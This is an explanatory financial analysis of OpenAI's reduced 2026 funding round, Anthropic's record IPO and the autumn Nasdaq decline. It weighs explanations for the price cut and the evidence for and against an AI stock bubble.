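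Competition for money probably mattered more. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) reported that Meta said it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned of a "scarcity of capital". OpenAI and Anthropic had already received 43% of startup investment worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷* (2026). Investors who had put that much into two companies had reason to hesitate before adding more.

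OpenAI's price cut of 11% was close to the fall in chipmakers' shares, whose main index had lost 11.6% in the six sessions to 14 October. The Nasdaq was less than 6% below its record when news of the cut came out, but it is a weaker comparison because it includes many companies that have little to do with AI. One would expect a cut of about this size if investors simply valued OpenAI like a listed AI company.

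### OpenAI's losses and its listing plans

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares. Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had in its entire history, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached nearly $50 billion in September, so its revenue for the quarter was probably no more than $12.5 billion. It therefore spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the same quarter, according to a report that Wheatley cites, and lost about three cents for every dollar of sales.

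Pay in shares doesn't use cash, but OpenAI was spending cash quickly too. The Information estimated that it would burn $45 billion in 2026, according to the website that published Faisal's article. At that rate, $30 billion would last eight months, long enough to reach a listing in the first half of 2027. The $11 billion that OpenAI received would last about three months. OpenAI also had money from its March round, which had been expected to last until it went public, so investors could reasonably ask why it needed more so soon.

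OpenAI called the new round "opportunistic", but investors familiar with the company told Reuters that OpenAI needed the money. 赵's *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐* reports that they pointed to its large commitments to build data centers. They also saw the round as a cushion in case the 2027 listing was delayed again.

When OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion in September, before the Nasdaq fell in October, investors already knew it would not go public until 2027. In August, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it didn't matter if Anthropic went first, because "we are running our own race", according to Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*.

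Fear of a *further* delay could still have lowered the price. In the example above, waiting another six months would explain the whole cut. Several other companies had put off listings that autumn, so this fear would have come partly from market conditions.

OpenAI defended itself by pointing to its growth, telling the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. A $1.25 trillion valuation would be about 12 times that forecast revenue. But annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November, which made the forecast harder to believe.

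### What investors told the Financial Times

According to The News International, investors' main objection by December was the valuation, followed by doubts that OpenAI could keep raising cash. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, adds that they were frustrated by how little they could learn about the company's finances and worried about how fast it was spending.

The complaint about disclosure arose partly from October's confusion over OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI is also a private company, so it doesn't have to publish the detailed accounts that would settle such doubts.

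Other investors blamed the market or Anthropic. One told the newspaper that the "air has come out of the bubble". Another, who owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

Objections to the $1.25 trillion valuation are consistent with every explanation. The figure might have seemed too high because listed shares had fallen, because OpenAI was losing so much money, or because Anthropic looked like a better investment. The complaints about cash and disclosure are more informative because they concern OpenAI in particular, and a rise in the Nasdaq would not have resolved them.

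The investors gave these reasons in December, a month after the target was cut. By then they had seen AI shares fall for several more weeks and knew the price of Anthropic's offering, so these may not be the reasons they held back in October. People with knowledge of the round had mentioned the fall in AI shares in October.

### The order of events

OpenAI did not lower its target valuation immediately after the revenue report of 8 October. Reuters reported on 19 October that the company was still seeking a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. The worst week of the Nasdaq's decline had also passed by then.

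| Date | Nasdaq's close, compared with its record | OpenAI's round |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | −1.5% | Newspapers report the lower revenue figure |
| 16 October | −5.3% | OpenAI is still asking for more than $1.4 trillion |
| 21 October | −3.2% | The new price is not yet public |
| 22 October | −5.8% | News of the $1.25 trillion price comes out |
| 29 October | −5.1% | Investors have one day left to commit |
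| 30 October | −7.8% | News of the $20 billion target comes out |

The price held for at least eleven days after the revenue report, which is some evidence that the report didn't force it down. Investors in the round may also have known the lower revenue figure before the public did. Landymore says OpenAI gave it to investors in September, the same month it first asked for $1.4 trillion. But big investors take time to study a company and bargain, so a two-week delay doesn't rule out the report as the cause.

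The stock market explanation has a similar problem. The Nasdaq fell sharply in the week to 16 October, but the reported price did not change. The index then recovered part of that loss over the next three trading days. If OpenAI agreed the new price during those days, it did so while the market was rising.

The fall on 22 October probably came too late to cause the price cut. Dina reported that investors had already been resisting the higher price. News of the cut did not cause that day's fall either. The earliest known notice of the cut is a one-line item, 第一财经's *OpenAI即将完成由阿联酋投资方领投的一轮最高规模达300亿美元的融资* (2026), timed at 5:29 a.m. on 23 October in Beijing, or 5:29 p.m. on the 22nd in New York, an hour and a half after the market closed. The original report could have appeared somewhat earlier, but news agencies usually relay a story this important within minutes.

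Other news explains the fall on 22 October better. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) attributed it to worries about AI spending. Meta's shares fell about 7% despite higher revenue than analysts had expected. Shares in the chip equipment maker Lam Research fell 11.8% after it warned that shortages would delay its shipments.

OpenAI had raised its price from $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion only in September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) described. The price cut reversed three quarters of that increase. OpenAI may have tried a price that few investors would accept, in which case the price could have fallen even if neither its finances nor the stock market had worsened.

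The smaller target is harder to explain by the level of the Nasdaq. On 29 October, the day before the deadline, the index was 0.7% higher than when news of the $1.25 trillion price came out. Investors had apparently found that price acceptable a week earlier, when OpenAI was reportedly close to raising up to $30 billion. If share prices in general had been their main concern, most should still have been willing to buy.

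But investors who followed AI shares more closely had reasons to pull back that week. Alphabet had its worst day ever on 29 October, and Intel's results came out that evening. The Nasdaq then fell 2.9% on the day of the deadline. An investor who had waited until the last day to sign could easily have decided to invest less. Reports of the smaller target seem to have come out after the market closed, since EconoTimes published its account at 8:31 p.m. New York time.

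### Competing with Anthropic's share sale

赵 reports that OpenAI was hurrying to finish the round before Anthropic's offering and met large investment funds and state-owned funds in mid-October, the same week Anthropic held an investor day. Some investors thought OpenAI was trying to secure their money before they could invest it in Anthropic.

Anthropic's offering was 2.7 times the size of OpenAI's original $30 billion target. Its buyers could also read detailed accounts before investing and sell their shares on the stock exchange later, while OpenAI's new shareholders might have to wait until some time in 2027 to sell.

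OpenAI also wanted to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic's accounts, Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic published them on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline. Their publication fits the timing of the cut in OpenAI's target better than the revenue report does. Investors who were willing to consider OpenAI on 22 October could now compare it with a rival that was close to breaking even.

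### Anthropic's price as a comparison

Anthropic's expected valuation also fell, by a quarter, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which suggests that OpenAI's own problems did not cause its 11% price cut. Young reported on 23 October that investors were already discussing the $1.5 trillion figure, so most of the fall happened in the same weeks as OpenAI's cut.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because $1.4 trillion was OpenAI's asking price and $2 trillion was what people expected Anthropic to be worth. Young also linked Anthropic's lower figure to a problem of its own, slowing revenue growth, although its revenue had still risen 45% in one quarter. Even so, both companies lost part of their hoped-for value at about the same time, which is the best evidence that the whole market affected OpenAI's price.

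Young also wrote that Anthropic had lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026. That can't be an operating loss, because Anthropic's operating losses over its whole history were below $13.5 billion, according to the Financial Times figures. The $80 billion may include accounting charges that involve no spending, or it may be a mistake, so it is not good evidence that Anthropic was in worse financial shape than OpenAI.

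Anthropic began trading on 19 November. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which comes to $81 billion. Faisal gives the amount as more than $100 billion, perhaps counting shares sold beyond the main offering. Even $81 billion is more than seven times what OpenAI had received by then.

A public offering can reach many people who can't buy into a private round, so Anthropic would probably have raised more in any case. The $11 billion OpenAI received was also close to what investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed in March, so OpenAI may have raised too little for its plans without losing many of its usual investors. But a general shortage of money for AI doesn't explain why OpenAI had trouble finding even $9 billion more while investors were putting at least nine times that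 into its closest competitor.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, but fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026). That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, more than people had expected before the October decline.

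The Nasdaq was lower on 4 December than on 30 October, so investors were distinguishing between AI companies rather than selling them all. But only about 5% of Anthropic's shares had been sold in the main offering, and a price set by trading in so few shares can change quickly.

The Financial Times reported on 1 December that Anthropic's lower-than-expected price had made it harder for OpenAI to defend its own. This argument was much weaker by the end of that week, because Anthropic was worth far more than $1.5 trillion. If comparison with listed companies were still the main obstacle, OpenAI should now find it easier to sell the rest of the round at $1.25 trillion. If it still can't, the more likely reason would be investors' doubts about OpenAI.

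### Which company was more expensive?

Huxiu (虎嗅网) argues that OpenAI was asking investors to pay more for each dollar of revenue than Anthropic was, even though OpenAI's business was doing worse. Whether this is true depends on how OpenAI counts sales through cloud partners.

| Company and accounting method | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, counting only its share of partner sales | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
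| OpenAI, counting partner sales in full | $1.25 trillion | $70 billion | 18 |
| Anthropic, counting partner sales in full | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI was more expensive than Anthropic by OpenAI's usual method, but cheaper when the same method is used for both. The $70 billion figure is doubtful, however, and an investor who didn't trust it would have had to use the first row.

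A lower price per dollar of revenue would have been reasonable for OpenAI in any case. Its costs were more than twice its revenue, so it would probably need to sell more shares before it became profitable, and each sale would dilute earlier investors' stakes. Anthropic's investors had less reason to expect such dilution.

### Other private companies

Other AI companies could still attract money in early October. Lambda, a neocloud, planned to raise up to $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion, according to headlines published with DoNews' *OpenAI年化营收较预期低200亿美元，拖累美股科技股下跌* (2026). The investment firm Blackstone and Coatue, an OpenAI investor, were to lead the round. Lambda's unfilled orders had grown from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. Nous Research, which makes open AI models and agents, had completed a $90 million round at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

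Neither example is a good test of whether falling shares shrank OpenAI's round. Both were reported by about 8 October, when the Nasdaq was close to its record, and Lambda's round was only a plan. Nous Research raised less than a hundredth of what OpenAI did, and many investors who can afford part of a $90 million round are too small to affect a $20 billion one. Several AI companies also delayed stock market listings that month, which suggests OpenAI was not the only one having trouble.

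Prices from the secondary market, where employees and early investors sell private shares, would be a better test. OpenAI doesn't set those prices, so they can fall before it lowers its own. A fall in September, while the Nasdaq was rising, would point to worries about OpenAI, whereas a steep fall only after 6 October would suggest that the stock market was the cause. EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026) reported that the betting website Polymarket was using one measure of these prices, from Nasdaq Private Market, to settle bets on whether OpenAI would be worth $1.25 trillion at the end of the year.

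SoftBank's publicly traded shares also reflect what investors think of OpenAI, since SoftBank owns a large stake, but they are a poor substitute for OpenAI's own price. 虎嗅网 reports that SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares and sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds. SoftBank's shares could fall because lenders were worried about its debt, even if investors' view of OpenAI had not changed.

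### Did OpenAI's troubles affect the stock market?

The smaller round could also have pushed shares down. If OpenAI raises less money, it may order less computing power from companies such as Oracle, whose shares would then fall. Investors comparing OpenAI with those companies would offer it even less. 虎嗅网 reports that Oracle has an agreement with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion and must finance data centers long before OpenAI pays to use them. It also reports that the extra interest investors want on Oracle's bonds has risen by 1.78 percentage points.

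News about OpenAI seemed to move shares on 8 October, when those of its suppliers fell after the revenue report. News about the funding round had much less effect. On 23 October, the first trading day after the lower price became public, the Nasdaq fell only 0.2% and technology shares in the S&P 500 rose. Suppliers depend on what OpenAI can spend, and on 22 October the company still seemed likely to raise up to $30 billion.

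The later cut reduced what OpenAI could spend by $10 billion, less than 2% of the roughly $600 billion it aimed to spend on computing by 2030. Suppliers had more reason to worry about whether OpenAI could raise the rest of that money than about the cut itself, since it had already struggled to raise $20 billion.

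## Whether an AI bubble had begun to burst

By 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq was 12.4% below its October record, a large enough fall to count as a correction. Investors and economists disagreed about whether it was also the start of a crash in AI shares. It was reasonable to think AI companies had become overpriced, but nobody could yet show that their share prices would keep collapsing for years rather than fall for a few months.

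The two sides disagree about whether AI revenue can repay the spending on data centers, whether losses would spread through debt, and whether prices will stay down.

### What a bubble is

*Is the AI industry in a bubble* defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. A share's fundamentals are the profits the company will eventually earn for its owners. Buyers may pay too much because they overestimate those profits. They may also ignore profits and buy because they expect to sell soon to someone who will pay more. The economist Gary Smith calls this the "Greater Fool Theory" in Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, and thinks it describes most AI stocks today.

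A bubble is hard to identify because nobody can observe future profits. Suppose a company will earn $50 billion next year and investors want a return of 9% a year. If profit then grows at a constant rate forever, the company is worth $50 billion divided by the difference between 9% and the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in profit | What the company is worth |
|---|---|
| 4% | $1 trillion |
| 5% | $1.25 trillion |
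| 6% | $1.67 trillion |

At a market value of $1.5 trillion, this company is overpriced if its profit grows 5% a year and a bargain if its profit grows 6%. Nobody can forecast growth decades ahead that accurately, so two careful analysts can disagree about whether the same price is a bubble.

According to Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, the Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama said in 2013 that the word "bubble" "drives me nuts" and challenged other economists to predict the next one. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and two colleagues took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), which found that a very steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely. But returns after such a rise were not unusually low on average, because share prices in some industries kept rising.

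Investors can be right that AI will succeed and still pay too much for AI shares. Railways, electricity, radio and the internet all changed the world, but the investment firm GMO (2026) points out that each also led to euphoria, too much investment and then a severe fall in share prices.

Even a correct warning can come too early to be useful. By December 2025, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had both voiced alarm about an AI bubble, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had acknowledged that one existed, according to *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). An investor who sold at the end of that year missed a rise of almost 19% to the Nasdaq's October record, and the index was still above its end-of-2025 level after two months of falling prices.

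Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's Justin Fox, who distinguishes a temporary correction from the end of a boom, which brings "years of falling valuations and disappointed expectations". Fox added that the end of the boom might already have begun. By his standard, no one could be sure that a bubble had started to burst in October 2026 until at least a year later.

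### The market in November and early December

The Nasdaq's steepest one-day fall came after October, on Thursday 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. It lost 5.5% and closed at 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). This took its total decline past 10%, the threshold for a correction. The index had been rising that week until the one-day fall erased the gain, as had happened in two of the October weeks.

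Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried that day about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the risk that the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow the construction of data centers. The last worry could lower share prices even without a bubble, because AI companies' shares are worth less if new rules are going to reduce their profits.

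| Date | Nasdaq at the close | Below the 6 October record | Above the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | 25,437 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 6 November | 24,579 | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% | 4.1% |

On 6 November technology shares rebounded, but the Nasdaq recovered less than a fifth of what it had lost the day before and ended the week down 3.4%, its fourth weekly loss in a row. Reuters took the rebound as a sign that investors still believed in the expansion of AI. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, said AI was still the dominant theme of a rising market, and he was still willing to give technology companies a chance to prove themselves.

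The S&P 500 rose 2.5% the following week, its first weekly gain since early October, even though big AI companies pulled it down on the Friday (CNA's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week* (2026)). That left the index almost exactly where it had been at the end of October.

The recovery didn't last. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), slightly below its level after the plunge of 5 November. Anyone who bought the index on 6 November had lost 1.6%. In late October, those who expected the boom to continue could point out that the index was still up more than 9% for the year, but by early December it had lost more than half of that gain.

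Chip stocks fell about twice as far as the Nasdaq, whose own decline looked like an ordinary correction. The main chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

### Were share prices too high?

US shares were extremely expensive by historical standards when the decline began. One measure, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. The S&P 500's CAPE was 41.07 on 1 October, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*. It has averaged about 17 since 1881, and peaked at 31.48 before the 1929 crash and 44.19 in 1999, according to The Spectator Australia.

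In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) prefers the Buffett indicator, the total market value of US shares divided by the country's GDP. At the end of September it was well above its dot-com peak. At the time, AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and had caused most of the indicator's recent rise, so Krugman also treats it as a measure of AI valuations. The indicator has the advantage of not requiring a forecast of AI revenue. But many large US companies earn much of their profit abroad, which GDP excludes, so the indicator can rise without anyone overpaying for shares.

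Ratios based on expected profits look very different. Nvidia's shares cost about 18 times its forecast profit on 19 October, which CEIBS contrasted with the speculative prices of some leading technology stocks in the dot-com boom. Econbrowser noted that by 20 November these forward ratios had fallen a long way for the biggest technology companies, while the CAPE was still very high.

Both descriptions can be accurate for the same share. Suppose a share costs $100, and the company earned an average of $2.50 per share a year over the past ten years but will earn $5.50 next year. The share costs 40 times its average past profit and about 18 times next year's profit. It is expensive if profits fall back to their old level and reasonably priced if they stay at the new one.

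Probably the best argument against a bubble is that profits in late 2026 were rising faster than share prices. The Straits Times reported on 23 October that S&P 500 companies were on track to increase third-quarter earnings by more than 32%. The index was up about 12% for the year. On those rough figures, investors were paying about 15% less for each dollar of profit than in January, whereas in a typical bubble they pay more.

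The counterargument is that an investment boom inflates profits while it lasts. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 billion for chips that cost $40 billion to make and will be useful for five years. The chipmaker records its whole profit at once, but the cloud company spreads the cost over five years. The table shows the effect on their profits before the chips have earned anything.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
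|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | +$60 billion | none | +$60 billion |
| Cloud company | −$20 billion | −$20 billion | −$100 billion |
| Both | +$40 billion | −$20 billion | −$40 billion |

In the first year the purchase adds $40 billion to the two companies' combined profit, even if nobody ever pays to use the chips. If the cloud company buys the same amount every year, the combined effect turns negative in the fourth year, but growing purchases would delay that. Some of the 32% rise in earnings therefore probably came from AI spending itself. Nvidia's low forward ratio has the same weakness, because the forecast profit depends on its customers continuing to buy.

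### A test based on 170 years of journalism

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge tried to identify bubbles from how the press writes about markets. They put the probability of a bubble in AI shares at as much as 97% in September 2026. London Business School published the result on 25 November. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) advised business leaders to prepare for a crash.

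The researchers used language models to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the models found substantive discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of the articles. The models scored each of these on several signs of speculation, such as the intensity of speculative stories about the market. The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008.

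The articles run from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers extended the resulting index to September 2026, according to Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). They combined the scores in three statistical models. One gave a 97% probability of a bubble, compared with 92% at the dot-com peak in 2000. The other two gave about 40%.

The models disagree widely, though they were built from the same articles. The 97% depends heavily on how one model weights the scores, so it is better to treat it as the top of a range. But even 40% is far above the historical average.

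When the researchers compared a month during a bubble with a normal month, the index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, and 94% of the time for the dot-com bubble (Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026)). Guessing would be right half the time, so the index is useful for telling bubbles apart from normal times but far from reliable. Wilkins mistakenly presents the 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash.

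Because bubbles are rare, a test of this quality produces many false alarms. Suppose the test gives an alarm in 68% of bubble months and 32% of normal ones, which is roughly the accuracy that 74% implies. If 100 of 1,000 months fell in bubbles, it would give 68 correct alarms and 288 false ones, so only 19% of its alarms would be correct. A very high reading, such as September's, is stronger evidence of a bubble than one just above the threshold.

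The researchers found the same weakness in journalists. On average the press implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but such crashes happened only 5.7% of the time. The warnings were informative when they became more intense than usual. "The press cries wolf all the time. But sometimes, the wolf does come," said Marco Grotteria, one of the researchers. According to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), using the index also reduced errors in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next twelve months by 11%, which is a real but small improvement.

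The language models that scored articles from 1999 had been trained on texts describing the crash of 2000, which may have made those scores more accurate. No such texts exist yet about the outcome of 2026, so the index could be less accurate now than it was for the past.

Other research on press coverage suggests that frequent warnings come well before a crash. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes a study of media coverage of shares that boomed and then collapsed. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo's shares intensified about a year before they peaked, but by the time they collapsed, there was half as much such talk as in 1997 and 1998. The Evidence-Based Investor goes further, calling widespread warnings reassuring and citing research on more than 5,000 crashes.

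This pattern gives some reason for concern about the autumn of 2026. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025 and had mostly died away by mid-January. The Nasdaq reached its record eleven months after the searches peaked, about the same delay as for Yahoo. One match could easily be a coincidence, and searches are not the same as newspaper coverage.

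The study covers September, before shares fell, so it can't show that a bubble was bursting. The headlines of both the school's article and Wilkins' report go beyond its findings. The researchers warned that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) also notes that none of the figures measures the chance of an imminent crash.

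### Experts who changed their minds

Several well-known skeptics became more confident as prices fell. In January the economist Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian answered "not yet" when asked about an AI bubble. By 18 November he put the chance that one existed at 70%, partly because the "smart money" was getting out of stocks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*).

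The reasoning is that a company's managers know its prospects better than outsiders do, so they prefer to sell new shares when the price is too high. More shares also need more buyers. *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* (Inker and Pease, 2026) raises the possibility that a growing supply of shares could end the boom even if demand for AI holds up. Anthropic's record share sale, in the same week as Lamont's estimate, fits this concern. But a fast-growing company may also sell shares because it has good uses for the money, and investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price had large gains by early December.

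On 12 November, in a conversation published as *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble. Eleven days later he published the essay announcing that the bubble had popped, although he admitted he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier. Little had changed in between except share prices and investors' mood. The later verdict is therefore partly a reaction to the fall and shouldn't count as separate evidence that the fall was a crash.

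Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in mid-November, "It's already a bubble," and pointed to the sums going into AI infrastructure (Landymore 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). An OpenAI investor, also quoted by Landymore, told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble" to explain why a private funding round had stalled. The remark is often cited in support of the same view, but it doesn't imply that a crash was coming, since a bubble can also deflate slowly.

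People who saw a bubble disagreed about how far along it was. In early October the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio thought it was close to bursting, while the cryptocurrency investor Mike Novogratz thought the mania had not yet peaked, according to 虎嗅网. In September, before the record, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) reported a forecast of a crash in 2027. On 10 October bettors on Polymarket gave only a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). The low figure may reflect the short deadline more than confidence in AI shares.

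Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist who took part in the conversation with Krugman, called AI "probably a bubble" but expected it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. If he is right on both counts, share prices could fall a long way while businesses use more AI every year, as happened with the internet after 2000.

### Can AI revenue repay the spending?

J.P. Morgan forecast $900 billion in worldwide AI capital expenditure for 2026. To give investors a 9% return over a five-year life, those assets would have to bring in about $230 billion a year after running costs. That covers only what companies built in 2026. Buildings last longer than chips, and if the average life is eight years, the figure falls to about $160 billion.

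OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers, had combined annualized revenue of about $117 billion in the autumn. Cloud companies also earn money from other AI customers, and companies such as Meta use AI to sell more advertising, so this is not the whole return on AI infrastructure. But it shows why David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia speaks of a "billion-dollar hole" between AI companies' earnings and the revenue needed to pay for the infrastructure (University of Maine at Augusta's *Economists Weigh the Risks of a Potential AI Bubble*).

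Continued rapid growth would soon close much of the gap. The two companies' revenue had roughly tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and one more doubling would bring it to about $230 billion. Analysts at the brokerage Wedbush reject the idea of a bubble on similar grounds and call AI the start of a "4th Industrial Revolution". But OpenAI's revenue stayed flat in October and November, which makes another quick doubling less certain, at least for that company.

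Many businesses have also set tighter limits on AI spending or moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese models, Landymore reports. The research firm Forrester expected companies to postpone a quarter of their planned AI spending to 2027, because fewer than a third of decision-makers could connect it to financial growth.

Even a large and useful AI industry might not be very profitable. Krugman argues that investors valued the leading AI companies as future Microsofts that could charge high prices for decades because they had few rivals. But open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, offer most of the same performance at a fraction of the cost. Competition would give customers much of AI's benefit through lower prices. EconoFact calls this outcome a profitability bust and notes that Google and Facebook found very profitable uses for earlier investments only after the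 dot-com crash.

The research firm New Constructs took this pessimism furthest. On 6 October, the day of the Nasdaq's record, it called Anthropic's planned listing the most ridiculous of 2026 and valued the company at about $150 billion, according to 鲍. At the time, investors expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

The New Constructs figure of $150 billion is a little over twice Anthropic's annualized revenue. If Anthropic stopped growing and kept 20% of its revenue as profit, that would be about eleven years' profit, a normal price for a company that isn't expected to grow. The valuation therefore makes sense only if growth is nearly over, which seems unlikely given that revenue had grown 45% in the latest quarter, or if competition keeps profits very thin. By 4 December the market valued Anthropic at almost fifteen times the New Constructs figure. Investors have so far not accepted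 New Constructs' view, though this doesn't prove it wrong, since its claim is that they overpay.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, looked for AI's effect on the wider economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Krugman similarly finds productivity growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. These findings do not rule out a much larger gain later, because businesses are still learning how to use AI.

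### Would losses spread through debt?

The damage from a bursting bubble depends largely on who borrowed to buy into it. The University of Barcelona paper *There is an artificial intelligence bubble* describes how the dot-com and housing bubbles both ended in recession, the first fairly mild and the second catastrophic. Most of the losses after 2000 fell on shareholders, who became poorer but didn't owe the money to anyone. After 2007, homeowners couldn't repay their mortgages, and banks lost money and cut their lending, which hurt businesses that had nothing to do with housing.

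Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, thinks the AI boom has too much debt as well as inflated prices. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October that technology giants were taking on obligations that don't appear as debt in their accounts, such as long leases on data centers. These obligations would add about $3 trillion over the next ten years. He expected a rise in long-term interest rates to burst the bubble by making it too expensive for AI companies to keep expanding.

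Government bond yields fell in the second half of October while AI shares were also falling, so the trigger that Sharma described was absent. Lenders demanded much higher interest from CoreWeave, but in early November they charged most companies no more for risk than they had in March. If AI losses had been spreading through the credit market, lenders should have demanded more from ordinary borrowers as well. But this evidence covers only a few weeks, and loans usually go bad long after share prices fall.

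Furman's estimates suggest that the direct damage to the US economy from a bust would be limited. Data center construction is one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3% so far because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Losing all of that would be painful, but the loss would be much smaller than in a severe recession.

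Sharma expects the shock to reach Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This fits Furman's point about imports, because foreign suppliers would lose many of the orders. Furman's 0.6% figure doesn't include the effects of large borrowers defaulting and lenders cutting back elsewhere. Someone who accepts Furman's figures can therefore still fear a crisis, but would need to show that banks or other important lenders stand to lose a great deal.

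### Earlier Nasdaq declines

The Nasdaq was 12.4% below its record two months after reaching it. The table compares this with earlier declines, using the index's closing levels.

| Peak | Fall after two months | Largest fall | Return to the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 33% | 78% | April 2015 |
| October 2007 | 7% | 56% | April 2011 |
| August 2018 | 13% | 24% | April 2019 |
| November 2021 | 11% | 36% | February 2024 |
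| July 2024 | 9% | 13% | October 2024 |
| October 2026 | 12% | 12% so far | |

The size of the fall after two months was a poor guide to what followed. The smallest early loss in the table, in 2007, preceded one of the two worst crashes. The two early losses closest to that of 2026 led to declines of 24% and 36%, from which the index recovered in eight months and a little over two years, respectively. Neither decline matches Fox's description of years of falling valuations.

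Krugman wrote in late November that AI stocks had already been through a decline roughly comparable to the first stage of the dot-com bust. The comparison holds only for the worst-hit AI shares, such as chipmakers, which had lost a quarter of their value in two months. The Nasdaq as a whole had fallen only about a third as far as it did in the two months after its March 2000 peak.

The Nasdaq would have to rise 14% from its level on 4 December to return to its record. After the 78% fall of 2000–2002, it had to rise about 350%, which took more than twelve years.

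A strong rally in the coming months would not rule out a crash either. Between late May and mid-July of 2000 the Nasdaq rose 35%, and investors could reasonably have thought the worst was over, but the index then lost almost three quarters of its value.
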